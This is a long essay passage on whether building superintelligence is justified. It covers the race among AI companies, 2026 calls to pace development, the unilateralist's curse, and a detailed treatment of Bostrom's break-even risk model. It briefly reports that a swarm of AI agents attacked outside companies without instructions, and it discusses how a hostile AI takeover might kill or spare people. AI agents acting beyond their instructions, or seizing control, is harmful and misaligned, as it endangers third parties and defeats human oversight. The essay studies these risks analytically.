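The best argument for joining the race is that a careful builder may lower the total risk. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the chance of disaster depends on how developers train and test their systems, and on whether they hold a system back when something looks wrong, rather than being fixed like a roll of "grim cosmic dice". He says he founded Anthropic on the theory that, by doing these things well and inducing rivals to copy it, the company could make the risk from AI lower than it would be otherwise.

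He calls this a race to the top. For example, when a candidate accepts a job at Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks her to tell the companies she turned down why. He says that after a few candidates do this, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He also admits that the strategy works best for a company in the lead, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field.

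A hypothetical example shows why that admission matters. Suppose that without the careful company, one of its rivals will build a superintelligence with a 20% chance of killing everyone. The careful company has a 30% chance of getting there first, with a system that has a 5% risk. If its presence doesn't affect the rivals, the total risk falls to (0.3 × 5%) + (0.7 × 20%) = 15.5%. On these numbers, joining saves hundreds of millions of lives on average. But if the competition makes the rivals hurry, so that their systems have a 30% risk, the total rises to 22.5%. The careful company does more harm than good if it pushes its rivals' risk above about 26%.

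Nobody knows the real figures, but the history is discouraging. Häggström recounts that DeepMind's founders wanted to create superintelligence for the benefit of all humanity. OpenAI's founders had a similar ideal but distrusted DeepMind, and distrust of OpenAI then led to Anthropic and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Each new company had a reason to think it would be the safer one, but each also added a competitor to the race. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi objects that Anthropic's strategy leads others to race to superintelligence as well as to compete on safety, which is a poor trade if even Anthropic's best practices are inadequate.

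Nielsen extends the worry to safety research. In the 2010s, Paul Christiano developed a method of training AI models on human feedback, which made them more polite and useful. The method was crucial to the launch of ChatGPT, whose success helped start a heavily funded AI race. Nielsen believes that many of the people working on alignment at OpenAI and Anthropic have made extinction or something similarly bad more likely, though he says he has never so desperately hoped to be wrong.

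Amodei replies that Anthropic's record vindicates the strategy, and that the company has several times given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission. That is some evidence of good faith, but it can't settle whether the total risk is lower, because we can't observe the world in which Anthropic was never founded. A builder who relies on this argument at least compares the right things, the total risk with him and without him. He should also be able to say what would persuade him that he was making things worse.

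### Calls for a slower pace

In 2026, many of the people running the AI race asked for it to be slowed down, which would have little point if the race were truly inevitable. In June, Anthropic became the first leading company to call for a globally coordinated mechanism for pausing AI development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). On July 28, employees of leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", as Nolan reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026). The signatories included Amodei and other senior executives.

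They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", according to the text reproduced in Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. This was less than a pause. The Decoder described it as wanting to be able to hit the brakes if necessary. They said they had not already slowed down because every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to do so alone. Leo Gao of OpenAI went further than the statement, and Axios quotes him as saying, "To survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race."

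In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models' capabilities. His reasons were that AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, and that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents, without instructions to do so, had attacked outside companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. He proposed giving independent evaluators the kind of access that employees have, then coordinating among companies in democratic countries, and then seeking agreement with authoritarian governments. He thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Sam Altman backed the proposal and promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators too, while Musk endorsed it but doubted that research itself would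 slow.

Politicians disagreed about whether to slow AI development. A few days before Amodei's essay, the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called coordinated pacing "likely the only" mechanism able to prevent a catastrophe, in a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026). But according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Donald Trump rejected a slowdown, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins", and China's *Global Times* described Amodei's plan as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. Alberto concludes that the slowdown won't happen.

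Amodei published his second essay on November 30. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* reports that Anthropic, acting on its own, postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, and used the time partly to fix more than 18,000 security issues. The company also promised to wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve the capabilities of future ones. Amodei recommended that the industry wait 60 to 90 days. He still considers stopping or pausing AI development altogether neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might build the technology first and because he thinks it can be built safely.

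Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers Anthropic's 14-day delay almost negligible. He had earlier compared Amodei's proposal to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon and slowing from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour, when the only safe thing to do is stop the car. He now thinks he should have said 85 instead of 50. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of Anthropic's models lie ahead once AI takes over its own improvement. On that assumption, delaying each generation by 14 days would add up to twelve weeks, far short of the year or two Amodei said would help. The 60 to 90 days Amodei wants the industry to adopt would add up to between twelve and eighteen months, about the length he said was needed. Even this longer delay would not be a complete halt, since developers could keep using older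 models in the meantime.

These events make it hard to argue that nobody can slow down. A company postponed its next model just after a record-breaking stock-market debut, without an accident forcing it to. But six weeks is a short delay, and no company has yet shown that it will give up its place in the race. The calls for coordination do show that many builders feel stuck in the race and would like to leave it together. That weakens "it's happening whether I do it or not" as an excuse for anyone with influence over the outcome. An engineer may be unable to stop the race by resigning, but if she really regrets it she should want an agreement that would stop it. A company head who cites the race as his reason for building, and then lobbies against such an agreement, is helping to keep the race going.

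We can't tell from the calls whether the builders are selfish. In the example of the two company heads, an agreement would suit people who cared only about themselves as well as people who cared about everyone.

### Too many optimists

Suppose no builder is selfish. Each cares about all of humanity, wants neither money nor fame, and will launch a superintelligence only if he sincerely judges that it's safe enough. Together they may still take too much risk, because a single builder who wrongly judges it safe enough can launch it.

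Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg named this problem the unilateralist's curse. It arises when each of several people can do something that affects everyone, whatever the others think. If the action is in fact harmful and each person has a chance *e* of wrongly judging it beneficial, independently of the rest, then the chance that at least one of *N* people goes ahead is:

*1 − (1 − e)ᴺ*

Suppose a launch would be a mistake, and ten teams, all of whose members want to live, each independently have a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that all ten get it right is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, so the chance that at least one launches is about 65%. With twenty teams, it is about 88%.

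When companies bid for an oil field without knowing how much oil it holds, the winner is likely to be the one that overestimated it most. Similarly, the first team to launch a superintelligence is likely to be one that underestimated the danger. That team's belief that the launch is safe should therefore give outsiders little comfort, because if the team hadn't believed it, somebody else would be launching instead.

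Ten real companies would make some of the same mistakes, because they read the same research and hire each other's staff. A misleading safety test might fool all of them. If they always made the same mistakes, the chance of a wrongful launch would be 10% however many companies there were. If they shared only some, it would lie somewhere between 10% and the 65% for independent mistakes.

Bostrom and colleagues propose that people in this position follow a principle of conformity, with each becoming less willing to act alone until the group as a whole is no more likely to act than it should be. One way to do this is to ask, "If I turn out to be the only one who thinks this is a good idea, is it still a good idea?" Another is to vote. If ten teams with independent 10% error rates launched only when at least six of them judged it safe, the chance of a wrongful launch would fall from 65%, when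 any team can launch alone, to about one in 6,800. As a historical example, the researchers cite American microbiologists, who agreed in 1974 to suspend research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. They resumed under agreed guidelines after a conference at Asilomar, California, the following year.

But a vote among those able to act may leave out people who could have acquired the ability and chose not to because they thought the project was a bad idea, as Bostrom and colleagues point out. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right about who started AI companies, a vote among the heads of those companies would leave out such people. The people the project would affect might also have a claim to vote, which raises the separate question of consent.

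The three researchers themselves raise a serious objection to the whole principle, which is that much of what we now call progress began with people who ignored the majority. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, secret documents about the Vietnam War, although most of the colleagues who had access to them would presumably have voted against it. The researchers concede that it isn't clear whether following the principle would have done good overall, but they suggest that people may remember the successes of lone rebels better than the failures. One failure they cite is that of Thomas Austin, who released a dozen or two European rabbits in Australia in 1859, expecting them to do little harm. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* presses the objection, but it overstates the researchers' concession by reading them as admitting that history is against them.

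I wouldn't rest much on the historical record here, whichever side it favours.

Australia survived the introduction of rabbits, and other countries could learn from its mistake. A society that tolerates mavericks can benefit from their good ideas and recover from most of the bad ones. But nobody can recover from extinction, and no society has past experience of it to learn from.

The curse also works in reverse when a project needs everyone's agreement, because one person who wrongly judges it harmful can block it. For example, although a single optimistic company may be enough to launch a superintelligence, a treaty to slow AI development might need both the United States and China, and reluctance from either government may be enough to prevent it.

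### The physicists who checked the atmosphere

Scientists have faced a shared risk of this kind before. As the Manhattan Project approached its first test explosion, some of its physicists wondered whether a nuclear detonation might start a chain reaction that ignited the atmosphere and ended life on Earth. According to Häggström, the consensus was that it probably wouldn't, but three of them studied the question more closely because so much was at stake. They too found that ignition was very unlikely, but they ended their report by saying that the complexity of the argument and the lack of satisfactory experiments made further work "highly desirable". The project carried out the Trinity test in July 1945. The atmosphere didn't ignite, and we now know that it couldn't have.

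The report is dated 1946, a year after the test, so we can't assume anyone had read its last sentence when the bomb went off. But Häggström's main point, that the people in charge went ahead without the certainty we have now, doesn't depend on the date.

The case partly supports the reassuring view of shared risk. The physicists would have died with everyone else, and they looked into the danger before the test, so they weren't reckless in the way a drunk driver is. But they had a war to win, and nobody asked the other two billion or so people on Earth how much remaining risk they would accept. If the physicists had been left with a one-in-a-million chance that the test would kill everyone, the expected number of deaths would have been more than 2,000. The same chance would have shortened the expected life of a physicist with forty years to live by about twenty minutes.

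Häggström sees a parallel in OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4. OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 probably couldn't yet copy itself and gather resources on its own, said further research was needed, and released the model. GPT-4 didn't cause a catastrophe either. The physicists, though, were asking whether a known reaction could sustain itself in air, and they could calculate how quickly it would lose energy. Nobody can yet do a comparable calculation for superintelligence, and several people building it put the danger far higher than "very unlikely".

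## The expected-value argument from certain death

Yudkowsky and Soares claim that if anyone builds superintelligence, everyone dies. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) replies that one could equally maintain that everyone dies if nobody builds it. About 170,000 people die every day, most of them from ageing and disease, and he thinks a superintelligence that did what people wanted could cure the diseases and reverse the ageing. His reply depends on how much life a launch could add, which he estimates in the paper.

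### Forty years against 1,400

In the simplest version of Bostrom's model, there are only two options, launching superintelligence now or never launching it.

Without superintelligence, people have 40 years left on average. Bostrom gets this figure by taking global life expectancy at birth, about 73, subtracting the median age of the world's population, a little over 30, and rounding. If a launch goes wrong, everyone dies at once. If it goes right, new medicine keeps everybody's yearly risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, which is about 0.07%. People would still have accidents, but at that rate they would live for 1 ÷ 0.0007 years on average, or roughly 1,400. A launch therefore raises life expectancy if

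*(1 − p) × 1,400 > 40*

which is true whenever *p* is below about 97%. This is the break-even risk, the catastrophe probability at which launching and not launching are equally good. A builder who puts *p* at 10% would, on these figures, be offering each living person 1,260 expected years in place of 40.

The result doesn't depend much on the exact numbers. The death rate for healthy people in their early twenties is 0.05% to 0.08% a year, which gives a life expectancy of 1,250 to 2,000 years and a break-even risk of 96.8% to 98%. Bostrom considers 1,400 years conservative, since superintelligence might also prevent many accidents, infections and suicides. In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he said he had picked the number "somewhat arbitrarily" to illustrate the point. If success brought only 400 years, the break-even risk would still be 90%.

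### The general formula

Bostrom also gives a formula that works for other lifespans and allows for life getting better as well as longer. It uses the hazard, meaning a person's chance of dying in a given year. If the hazard never changes, average remaining life is 1 divided by the hazard, so a hazard of one in forty means forty years. The formula has four symbols besides *p*:

- *m₀* is the yearly hazard without superintelligence (1/40, or 0.025).
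- *m₁* is the yearly hazard after a successful launch (1/1,400, or about 0.0007).
- *q₀* is how good a year of life is without superintelligence.
- *q₁* is how good a year of life is after a successful launch.

Without superintelligence, a person can expect 1/*m₀* years, each worth *q₀*, for a total of *q₀*/*m₀*. With it, she has a probability of 1 − *p* of getting *q₁*/*m₁* and otherwise gets nothing. So a launch is better for her if

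*(1 − p) × q₁/m₁ > q₀/m₀*

Multiplying both sides by *m₁*/*q₁* and rearranging gives

*p < 1 − (q₀ × m₁) / (q₁ × m₀)*

The right-hand side is the break-even risk. Bostrom works it out for two lifespans and three levels of quality:

| Quality of a year after success, compared with now | Break-even risk if success brings 1,400 years | Break-even risk if success brings 60 years |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 97.1% | 33.3% |
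| Twice as good | 98.6% | 66.7% |
| Ten times as good | 99.7% | 93.3% |

In the last column, superintelligence improves medicine but can't stop ageing, so people gain only 20 years. If those years are no better than the ones we have now, the break-even risk falls to one third.

Put more simply, if success makes a person's remaining life *k* times as valuable, the break-even risk is 1 − 1/*k*. In the main example, *k* is 35, because 1,400 is 35 times 40. Bostrom's very high figure therefore comes from the assumption that success multiplies lifespans. Someone who expects superintelligence to add a decade or two, as vaccines and antibiotics did, would have a much lower break-even risk.

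### Russian roulette or surgery

In 2023, the lawyer and philosopher Tam Hunt and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy compared the development of superintelligence to Russian roulette "with a live round in almost every chamber". They believe that nobody can control an AI that improves itself, because people can't explain, predict or check the choices of something far more intelligent than themselves. Stuart Russell, who wrote one of the standard textbooks on AI, used the same comparison in February 2026. *Big Tech execs playing 'Russian roulette' in the AI arms race* (Bove, 2026) reports him saying that governments were failing in their duty by letting private companies play the game with everyone on Earth.

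Bostrom thinks the comparison is misplaced. He prefers to compare the situation to that of a patient with advanced heart disease who is considering a bypass operation. Without it, she might live several more months, with a small but gradually growing risk of dying each day. The operation could kill her immediately, but if it succeeds, she will have many more years in better health.

These analogies differ mainly in their baselines. A healthy man who would otherwise live another forty years loses nearly seven of them on average by playing Russian roulette with one bullet in six chambers, and he gains nothing. But if he has a disease that will kill him tomorrow, and surviving the game would cure it, playing is clearly better than not playing, even though the revolver is just as dangerous.

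On Bostrom's figures, playing Russian roulette with five bullets in six chambers would still raise life expectancy, to 233 years. It would take 34 bullets in 35 chambers to bring it back down to 40. Hunt and Yampolskiy don't put a number on the risk, and may well think it is higher than that. But they also assert that "there's no hurry to develop superintelligence", which is an assumption about what happens without it. That may be true for humanity, which could wait a century and still be here, but it isn't true for a man of eighty who hopes superintelligence will save him.

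The surgical analogy also has a misleading baseline. Bostrom's heart patient should accept a dangerous operation because she has only months to live, but the average person in his model has forty years. If the gamble is worthwhile for a healthy thirty-year-old, it is because of the size of the prize, so a closer comparison would be an experimental operation that might cure her of ageing.

Russell's complaint is also partly about who makes the decision. A company that fires a gun at someone's head without asking doesn't answer him by showing that the odds were in that person's favour. One commenter on Bostrom's paper similarly objected that the surgical analogy lets a utilitarian planner, rather than the patient, decide when to operate. Bostrom replied that the patient presumably makes the final decision, but that one can still analyse the trade-offs to inform it. This is a fair defence of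 doing the calculation, but it doesn't give a builder the patient's permission.

### What the 97% figure means

Bostrom denies claiming that a 97% risk of killing everyone is acceptable. In the discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he says the model shows only that launching raises life expectancy up to that level of risk, if its assumptions hold. He included it because he had seen opponents of AI claim or insinuate the opposite. The model ignores how the gains are distributed and treats each extra century as worth as much as the last. Later models add impatience, risk aversion and the option of waiting, which can change the result considerably.

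He also restricts the paper to the interests of people who already exist. He says he wouldn't argue that this is the correct moral view, but he regards it as one component of a more plausible view and worth working out separately. He adds that the analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

His wording contributed to the misreading, though. He titled the tables of break-even risks "Acceptable AI-risk". In the version of the paper on his website, he writes that it becomes "clear" that our life expectancy is higher if superintelligence arrives reasonably soon, but in the version on the discussion forum he writes "plausible". Another critic complained that he often leaves out the condition on his conclusions. For example, he concludes that surgery is the appropriate analogy without adding that this holds only for someone who sets future generations aside.

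One reader tested the 97% figure by supposing we could kill 97% of people, chosen at random, to give the rest 1,400 years of life each. This would raise the average lifespan from 40 years to 42 and so pass Bostrom's test, but most people would find it monstrous. The reader argued that anyone who rejects this trade should also reject a 97% chance of killing everyone, since that has the same average and might also end the human race.

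Bostrom's main answer is that the model was never meant to show what is acceptable. He adds that there may be a moral difference between killing people by lottery and allowing technological progress to continue, and that the lottery leaves some people with vastly longer lives than others. The distinction between killing and allowing may help a government deciding whether to ban superintelligence. It helps a builder much less, because the builder would be launching it.

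The thought experiment shows that a rise in average lifespan isn't enough to justify a gamble with other people's lives. But it is most persuasive near the break-even point, where the average gain is tiny. At a *p* of 10%, the corresponding lottery would kill one person in ten and give each of the others 1,400 years. Many people would still refuse to run it, even though it would give people more than thirty times as much life on average.

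### Would success bring long lives soon?

In Bostrom's model, a launch that doesn't kill everyone gives everyone 1,400 years of life. But *p* is only the chance that everyone dies, so 1 − *p* also includes outcomes where superintelligence kills nobody but does little to cure disease or ageing. To use the 1,400-year figure, we have to assume that superintelligence would end ageing in time for people now alive, and that most of them would get the treatment.

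Healthy 20-year-olds are the best evidence that this is possible. Their bodies already have the death rate that Bostrom assumes, so medicine would have to restore and maintain a condition that every older adult has already been in. He imagines doctors regrowing the neurons that Alzheimer's patients have lost, destroying every cell of a tumour without the side effects of chemotherapy, and returning clogged arteries to a youthful state. An AI that far exceeded the best human scientists would presumably find such treatments sooner. It wouldn't have to find them all at once, because a treatment that gave a seventy-year-old another twenty healthy years would also give her that long to wait for a better one.

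Nobody has yet restored an old person to youth, however, and Bostrom himself describes progress in longevity medicine as slow so far. More intelligence would speed up the thinking involved in the research, but doctors would still have to try the treatments on people. Testing directly whether a drug keeps seventy-year-olds alive to a hundred takes thirty years. Doctors could shorten the wait by using an early sign that predicts long life, but they would first need evidence that the sign was reliable.

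Bostrom doubts that AI just short of superintelligence would reduce death rates quickly, because many medical innovations need extensive clinical trials and then more time to reach enough of the world's population. Superintelligence might design better trials, or understand the body well enough to need fewer. But regulators and patients would have to trust its predictions, and they would have good reason to be careful with a system that had recently seemed capable of killing them.

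A delay in the cure for ageing makes surprisingly little difference to Bostrom's result. Suppose the cure reaches people twenty years after a successful launch, and they die at today's rate until then. About 61% would live to receive it, so the average lifespan after success would be 865 years instead of 1,400, and the break-even risk would be 95%. With a delay of a hundred years, the break-even risk would still be 74%.

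That last figure is too high, because everyone in the model has the same yearly risk of death, whatever their age. In the model, 8% of the people alive today, including 8% of today's eighty-year-olds, would still be alive in a hundred years. In reality, almost the only survivors would be some of today's youngest children. A cure that took a century would do almost nothing for people now alive, so nearly all of the case for gambling on their behalf would disappear. The argument therefore can still hold if the cure takes ten or twenty years, but not for many of the old and sick people whose deaths make it sound urgent.

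Access could matter more than delay. Another commenter asked why we should expect everyone to get the treatment, when rich people or powerful countries might keep it to themselves. If it reached 10% of people and the rest lived as long as they would have anyway, average life expectancy would be 176 years and the break-even risk would be 77%. If it reached 1%, the break-even risk would be 25%. If it reached only the world's 3,000 or so billionaires, average life expectancy would rise by about four hours, and the break-even risk would be about one in 80,000.

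The same figures apply if access is equal but success is uncertain. A 10% chance that a harmless superintelligence cures ageing for everybody gives the same average as a certainty that it does so for a tenth of us. So someone who thinks that *p* is 30%, and that a superintelligence that spares us has a 1% chance of ending ageing, should expect the launch to shorten lives on average.

An average also hides unequal benefits. If 10% of people get the treatment, the other 90% bear the full risk of a launch but gain no extra years. Their break-even risk is zero unless their lives improve in other ways.

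It is unclear how many people would get the treatment. Many people still lack basic health measures today. Life expectancy at birth in the richest countries can exceed that in the poorest by more than 25 years, as Bostrom notes, and much of this gap comes from differences in access to things that are already cheap to provide, such as clean water and vaccines. But superintelligence might make both the drugs and the robots that deliver them almost free, and a government would have trouble justifying to its voters a decision to withhold such a cheap cure. Bostrom concedes that it would be hard for the treatment to have much effect worldwide if it stayed expensive.

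Some people don't want to live 1,400 years. Bostrom discusses a view he calls the "full cup", on which it is bad to die before about seventy, but living far past that age is not much better than reaching it. On this view the extra centuries count for little, so a launch would have to be justified by its effect on the quality of life. If it doubled the quality of the forty years we expect anyway but added no extra years, the break-even risk would be 50%.

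Bostrom thinks the full-cup view is mostly a reaction to the illness and loneliness that now come with old age. He cites a 1998 study by Tsevat and colleagues of hospital patients aged eighty and over. More than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health, and the people who made decisions for them underestimated this reluctance. The study is good evidence that very old people want to keep living even when they are ill, but weaker evidence about whether they would risk their remaining years for a chance of several centuries.

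### Fates worse than death

Bostrom's model gives death a value of zero and includes no worse outcome. Several commenters objected, and one pointed out that fates worse than death already occur every day. Bostrom excludes "arcane" considerations, such as the possibility that we live in a simulation, but he doesn't list lasting misery or enslavement among them. Medical technology that could keep people alive and well for 1,400 years could also be used to prolong their suffering.

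To put this in the model, let *p* in this passage stand for the probability of any failure, whether or not it kills everyone. Suppose that nine failures in ten kill everyone. The tenth leaves people in a condition as bad for them as 14,000 good years would be good, perhaps because it lasts ten times as long as the good life they hoped for, or because each year of it is ten times as bad as a good year is good. A launch is now better than the baseline if

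*(1 − p) × 1,400 − p × 0.1 × 14,000 > 40*

The left-hand side simplifies to 1,400 − 2,800*p*, so the break-even risk is 1,360 ÷ 2,800, or about 49% instead of 97%. The 14,000 is arbitrary, but the result depends on how bad the fate is multiplied by how often it follows failure. A fate ten times worse that followed one failure in a hundred would have the same effect.

This change badly undermines any defence of the gamble that relies on its being worthwhile at an 80% risk. It matters much less for a builder who thinks the chance of failure is 10%, because on the new figures, the gamble at that risk still gives people the equivalent of 1,120 good years on average.

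Bostrom's argument is more vulnerable to bad outcomes that involve no technical failure. One commenter imagines that powerful people make superintelligence obey them and use it to rule everyone else for ever. The engineers would have solved their problem and nobody need have died, so Bostrom's model would count the launch as a success. But if more than about 9% of the launches counted as successes were as bad as 14,000 good years are good, launching would be worse than the baseline even if *p* were zero.

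Another commenter replied that rulers would have no economic reason to enslave people once machines did every job better. Only a sadist would then want to make them suffer, and a merely selfish ruler could make everyone comfortable while giving up almost nothing. The first commenter answered that powerful people also want to feel socially dominant, and that cheap robots wouldn't change that.

Nobody knows how likely such a regime is. Past tyrants are a reason for worry, although none of them could have made all their subjects rich at negligible cost to themselves. A builder who uses the expected-value argument should at least include this risk, particularly if he expects to be one of the people who control the AI.

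### Surviving a hostile AI

Bostrom also makes a correction in the other direction, because an AI that took over the world might not kill everyone. He therefore suggests that the highest tolerable chance of launching a misaligned superintelligence, one whose goals conflict with ours, could be above 97% and "plausibly as high as 100%".

One work he cites is Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, in which Greenblatt argues that a takeover would kill a large fraction of people but that literal extinction seems unlikely. Greenblatt warns that the topic is very speculative and that he put little effort into the notes. *But why would the AI kill us?* argues instead that an AI truly indifferent to us would destroy all sentient life that began on Earth. The usual reasoning is that it would use the land, energy and matter we need to live for its own purposes. The usual reply is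 that sparing us would take very little of such a powerful system's resources, so even a slight concern for us might be enough.

If a takeover killed half of humanity and the other half lived out their normal forty years, people would live another 20 years on average instead of zero. The break-even chance of a takeover would then rise from 97.1% to 98.6%. It would be 99.3% if a quarter of people died and 97.4% if nine-tenths died. On these figures, Greenblatt is right to say that it shouldn't change most people's actions much whether they expect a takeover to kill 25% or 90% of people.

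The tolerable chance would reach 100% only if the overall average were above forty years, counting those who died as zero. If half of humanity died, the survivors would need to live for more than eighty years on average. If nine-tenths died, they would need more than four hundred. A hostile AI would therefore have to give its survivors much longer lives than they could expect today, which is possible but strange to rely on.

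People who survive a takeover could suffer a fate worse than death. Suppose again that a tenth of failures lead to the terrible fate described above, but in the other nine-tenths only half of humanity dies and the rest live out their forty years. The break-even risk rises only from 48.6% to 48.9%. Sparing half of humanity makes so little difference because an ordinary life adds only forty years to the total, while the terrible fate subtracts 14,000.

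## How impatience, risk aversion and the option to wait change the result

Bostrom's break-even risk of 97% applies to people who value a year of life a thousand years from now as much as one next year, and who must launch superintelligence now or never. When he drops these assumptions, the highest risk worth taking is much lower, though he advises readers not to fixate on the specific numbers.

### Impatience

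Someone with a discount rate of 3% values a year of life about 3% less for every year she has to wait for it. A year of life 23 years away is worth half as much to her as this one, and a year of life a century away is worth about a twentieth as much. The discount rate reflects only her impatience, because the hazard already covers the chance that she will be dead by then.

If the hazard and the discount rate never change, the discounted value of a person's remaining life is 1 divided by the sum of the two rates. Without superintelligence, that is 1 ÷ (0.025 + 0.03), so her 40 years count as 18.2. After a successful launch, it is 1 ÷ (0.0007 + 0.03), so her 1,400 years count as 32.6. Success now makes her remaining life less than twice as valuable, so the break-even risk falls to 1 − 18.2/32.6, or about 44%.

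| Yearly discount rate | What 40 years count as | What 1,400 years count as | Break-even risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40 | 1,400 | 97% |
| 1.5% | 25 | 63.6 | 61% |
| 3% | 18.2 | 32.6 | 44% |
| 5% | 13.3 | 19.7 | 32% |

The figures for impatient people are calculated from Bostrom's assumptions and don't appear in his paper, but they agree with his tables. Bostrom lists the best choice at several levels of risk if safety research makes no progress. At a discount rate of 1.5%, the best choice is to launch at once if the risk is 50% and never to launch if it is 80%. At a discount rate of 3% or 5%, it is to launch at once if the risk is 20% and never to launch if it is 50%.

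At a 3% discount rate, the length of the new lives hardly matters. Even a life that never ended would count as 33.3 years, which would raise the break-even risk from 44% to 45%. The quality of those lives matters much more, because the improvement starts soon after the launch. The break-even risk would be 72% if life after success were twice as good as now, and 94% if it were ten times as good.

A 3% discount rate may describe how people choose without being a good guide to what is good for them. At that rate, a thirty-year-old would give up a year of life at 65 for a little over four months now. People do sometimes neglect their old age like this, but they may well regret it at 65. A better reason to discount the distant future is that the person you become in eight hundred years might share few of your memories or concerns. That would justify caring less about later centuries but not about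 your sixties.

### Risk aversion over length of life

A perfectly patient person might still not think that 1,400 years are 35 times as good as 40. Ten more years probably matter more to someone who would otherwise live another thirty than to someone who would otherwise live another 1,390. Bostrom represents this by making the value of *x* years proportional to *x* raised to the power 1 − *γ*. The number *γ* is the curvature. When it is zero, every year counts equally, and the higher it is, the faster extra years lose value. An immediate launch is then better than none if

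*(1 − p) × 1,400^(1 − γ) > 40^(1 − γ)*

so the break-even risk is 1 − (40/1,400)^(1 − *γ*). With no discounting, his medium curvature of 0.26 gives about 93%, and a curvature of 0.8 gives about 51%.

We also calculated these two percentages from Bostrom's assumptions. We can't check them directly against his tables, because all the tables with curvature also assume some impatience, usually a 3% discount rate, and a life that is twice as good after success. If we add a 3% rate and the better life, a curvature of 0.26 gives a break-even risk of 61%. This is consistent with his table, where launching at once is best at a risk of 50% and never launching is best at 80%. If success made life longer but no better, the same discount rate and curvature would give a break-even risk of 35%.

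His curvatures run from 0.15 to 0.35, a range he takes from health economics studies of how people value different lengths of life. Within that range, the undiscounted break-even risk stays between 90% and 95%. But many people may be more cautious than this. He remarks that few would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining lifespan or killed them at once. Someone with a curvature of 0.26 would also refuse it, but she would accept the gamble if the chance of death were just under 40%. It is hard to imagine many healthy people with forty years left taking a 39% chance of dying today to get eighty.

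You can find your own curvature by asking what risk of immediate death you would accept to double your remaining life.

| Highest risk accepted to double remaining life | Curvature | Break-even risk for 1,400 years |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 97% |
| 40% | 0.26 | 93% |
| 13% | 0.8 | 51% |
| 5% | 0.93 | 23% |
| 1% | 0.99 | 5% |

The last column falls so fast because going from 40 years to 1,400 is only slightly more than five doublings. Someone who would accept a 5% risk for one doubling would accept about 23% for five, since 0.95⁵ is about 0.77.

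This test may make people look more cautious than they are. A person who imagines forty extra years may picture them in a nursing home, or may refuse the gamble because her children need her now. The studies asked people more carefully. But nobody has ever had to choose between forty years and 1,400, so any curve we fit to ordinary choices has to extend far beyond them. Bostrom also tries an exponential curve, on which the value of a longer life eventually levels off. He reports that it usually fits people's choices less well than the power function. Without discounting, his version of it gives a break-even risk of 85%, compared with 93% for the power function. The choice of curve therefore makes a noticeable difference for very long lives, even though he set the two curves to match at one scale.

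Differences in risk aversion between people matter for the charge of selfishness. The captain who steered for the treasure did his crew no wrong partly because they all had the same appetite for risk. Suppose instead that *p* is 30%, that a builder would accept a 40% risk to double his life, and that his neighbour would accept only 5%. Launching is a very good bet for him and a bad one for her, even if they are the same age and would get the same treatment. He could sincerely believe that launching was good for her too.

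### How long to wait

A patient can sometimes postpone an operation until surgeons get better at it, at the risk of dying first. Bostrom's next model applies this to superintelligence. Safety research lowers the catastrophe probability every year, while people go on dying at the usual rate. If every year of life counts equally, the wait that gives people the longest lives on average is

*t\* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]*

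- *t\** is the best number of years to wait.
- *p₀* is the catastrophe probability if the launch happened today.
- *r* is the rate at which safety research lowers that probability. If the risk falls by a fraction *g* each year, *r* is −ln(1 − *g*), so a fall of 10% a year gives 0.105.
- *m₀* and *m₁* are a person's yearly hazards without superintelligence and after a successful launch, 0.025 and 0.0007.
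- ln is the natural logarithm. If the number in square brackets is 1 or less, the best wait is zero.

Suppose the risk today is 50% and falls by 10% a year. The number in brackets is 0.5 × 0.130/0.0243, or about 2.68. Its natural logarithm is 0.987, and dividing that by 0.105 gives a wait of 9.4 years, as in Bostrom's table. By then the risk has fallen to about 19%.

The formula compares the years of life gained from one more year of research with those lost to deaths during that year. At the start, a year's wait lowers the risk by five percentage points, which gives each person an average of 0.05 × 1,400 = 70 more years of life. But 2.5% of people die during that year, and each loses a 50% chance of 1,400 years, an average loss of 17.5 years across everyone, so waiting is clearly worthwhile. When the risk is down to 19%, another year lowers it by less than two points, and the gain no longer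 exceeds the loss.

In this example, launching at once gives people 700 years on average, and waiting 9.4 years gives them about 910, even though a fifth of them die in the meantime. Launching at a 50% risk is much better than never launching but worse than waiting, so a builder can't justify it by comparing it only with never launching. If he can wait and safety research is making progress, the risk at which he should launch is 19%, not 97%, even without any impatience or risk aversion.

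The result depends heavily on how fast the research goes:

| Yearly fall in risk | Launch once the risk is below | Wait if the risk starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 97% | none |
| 1% | 69% | none |
| 10% | 19% | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.7 years |

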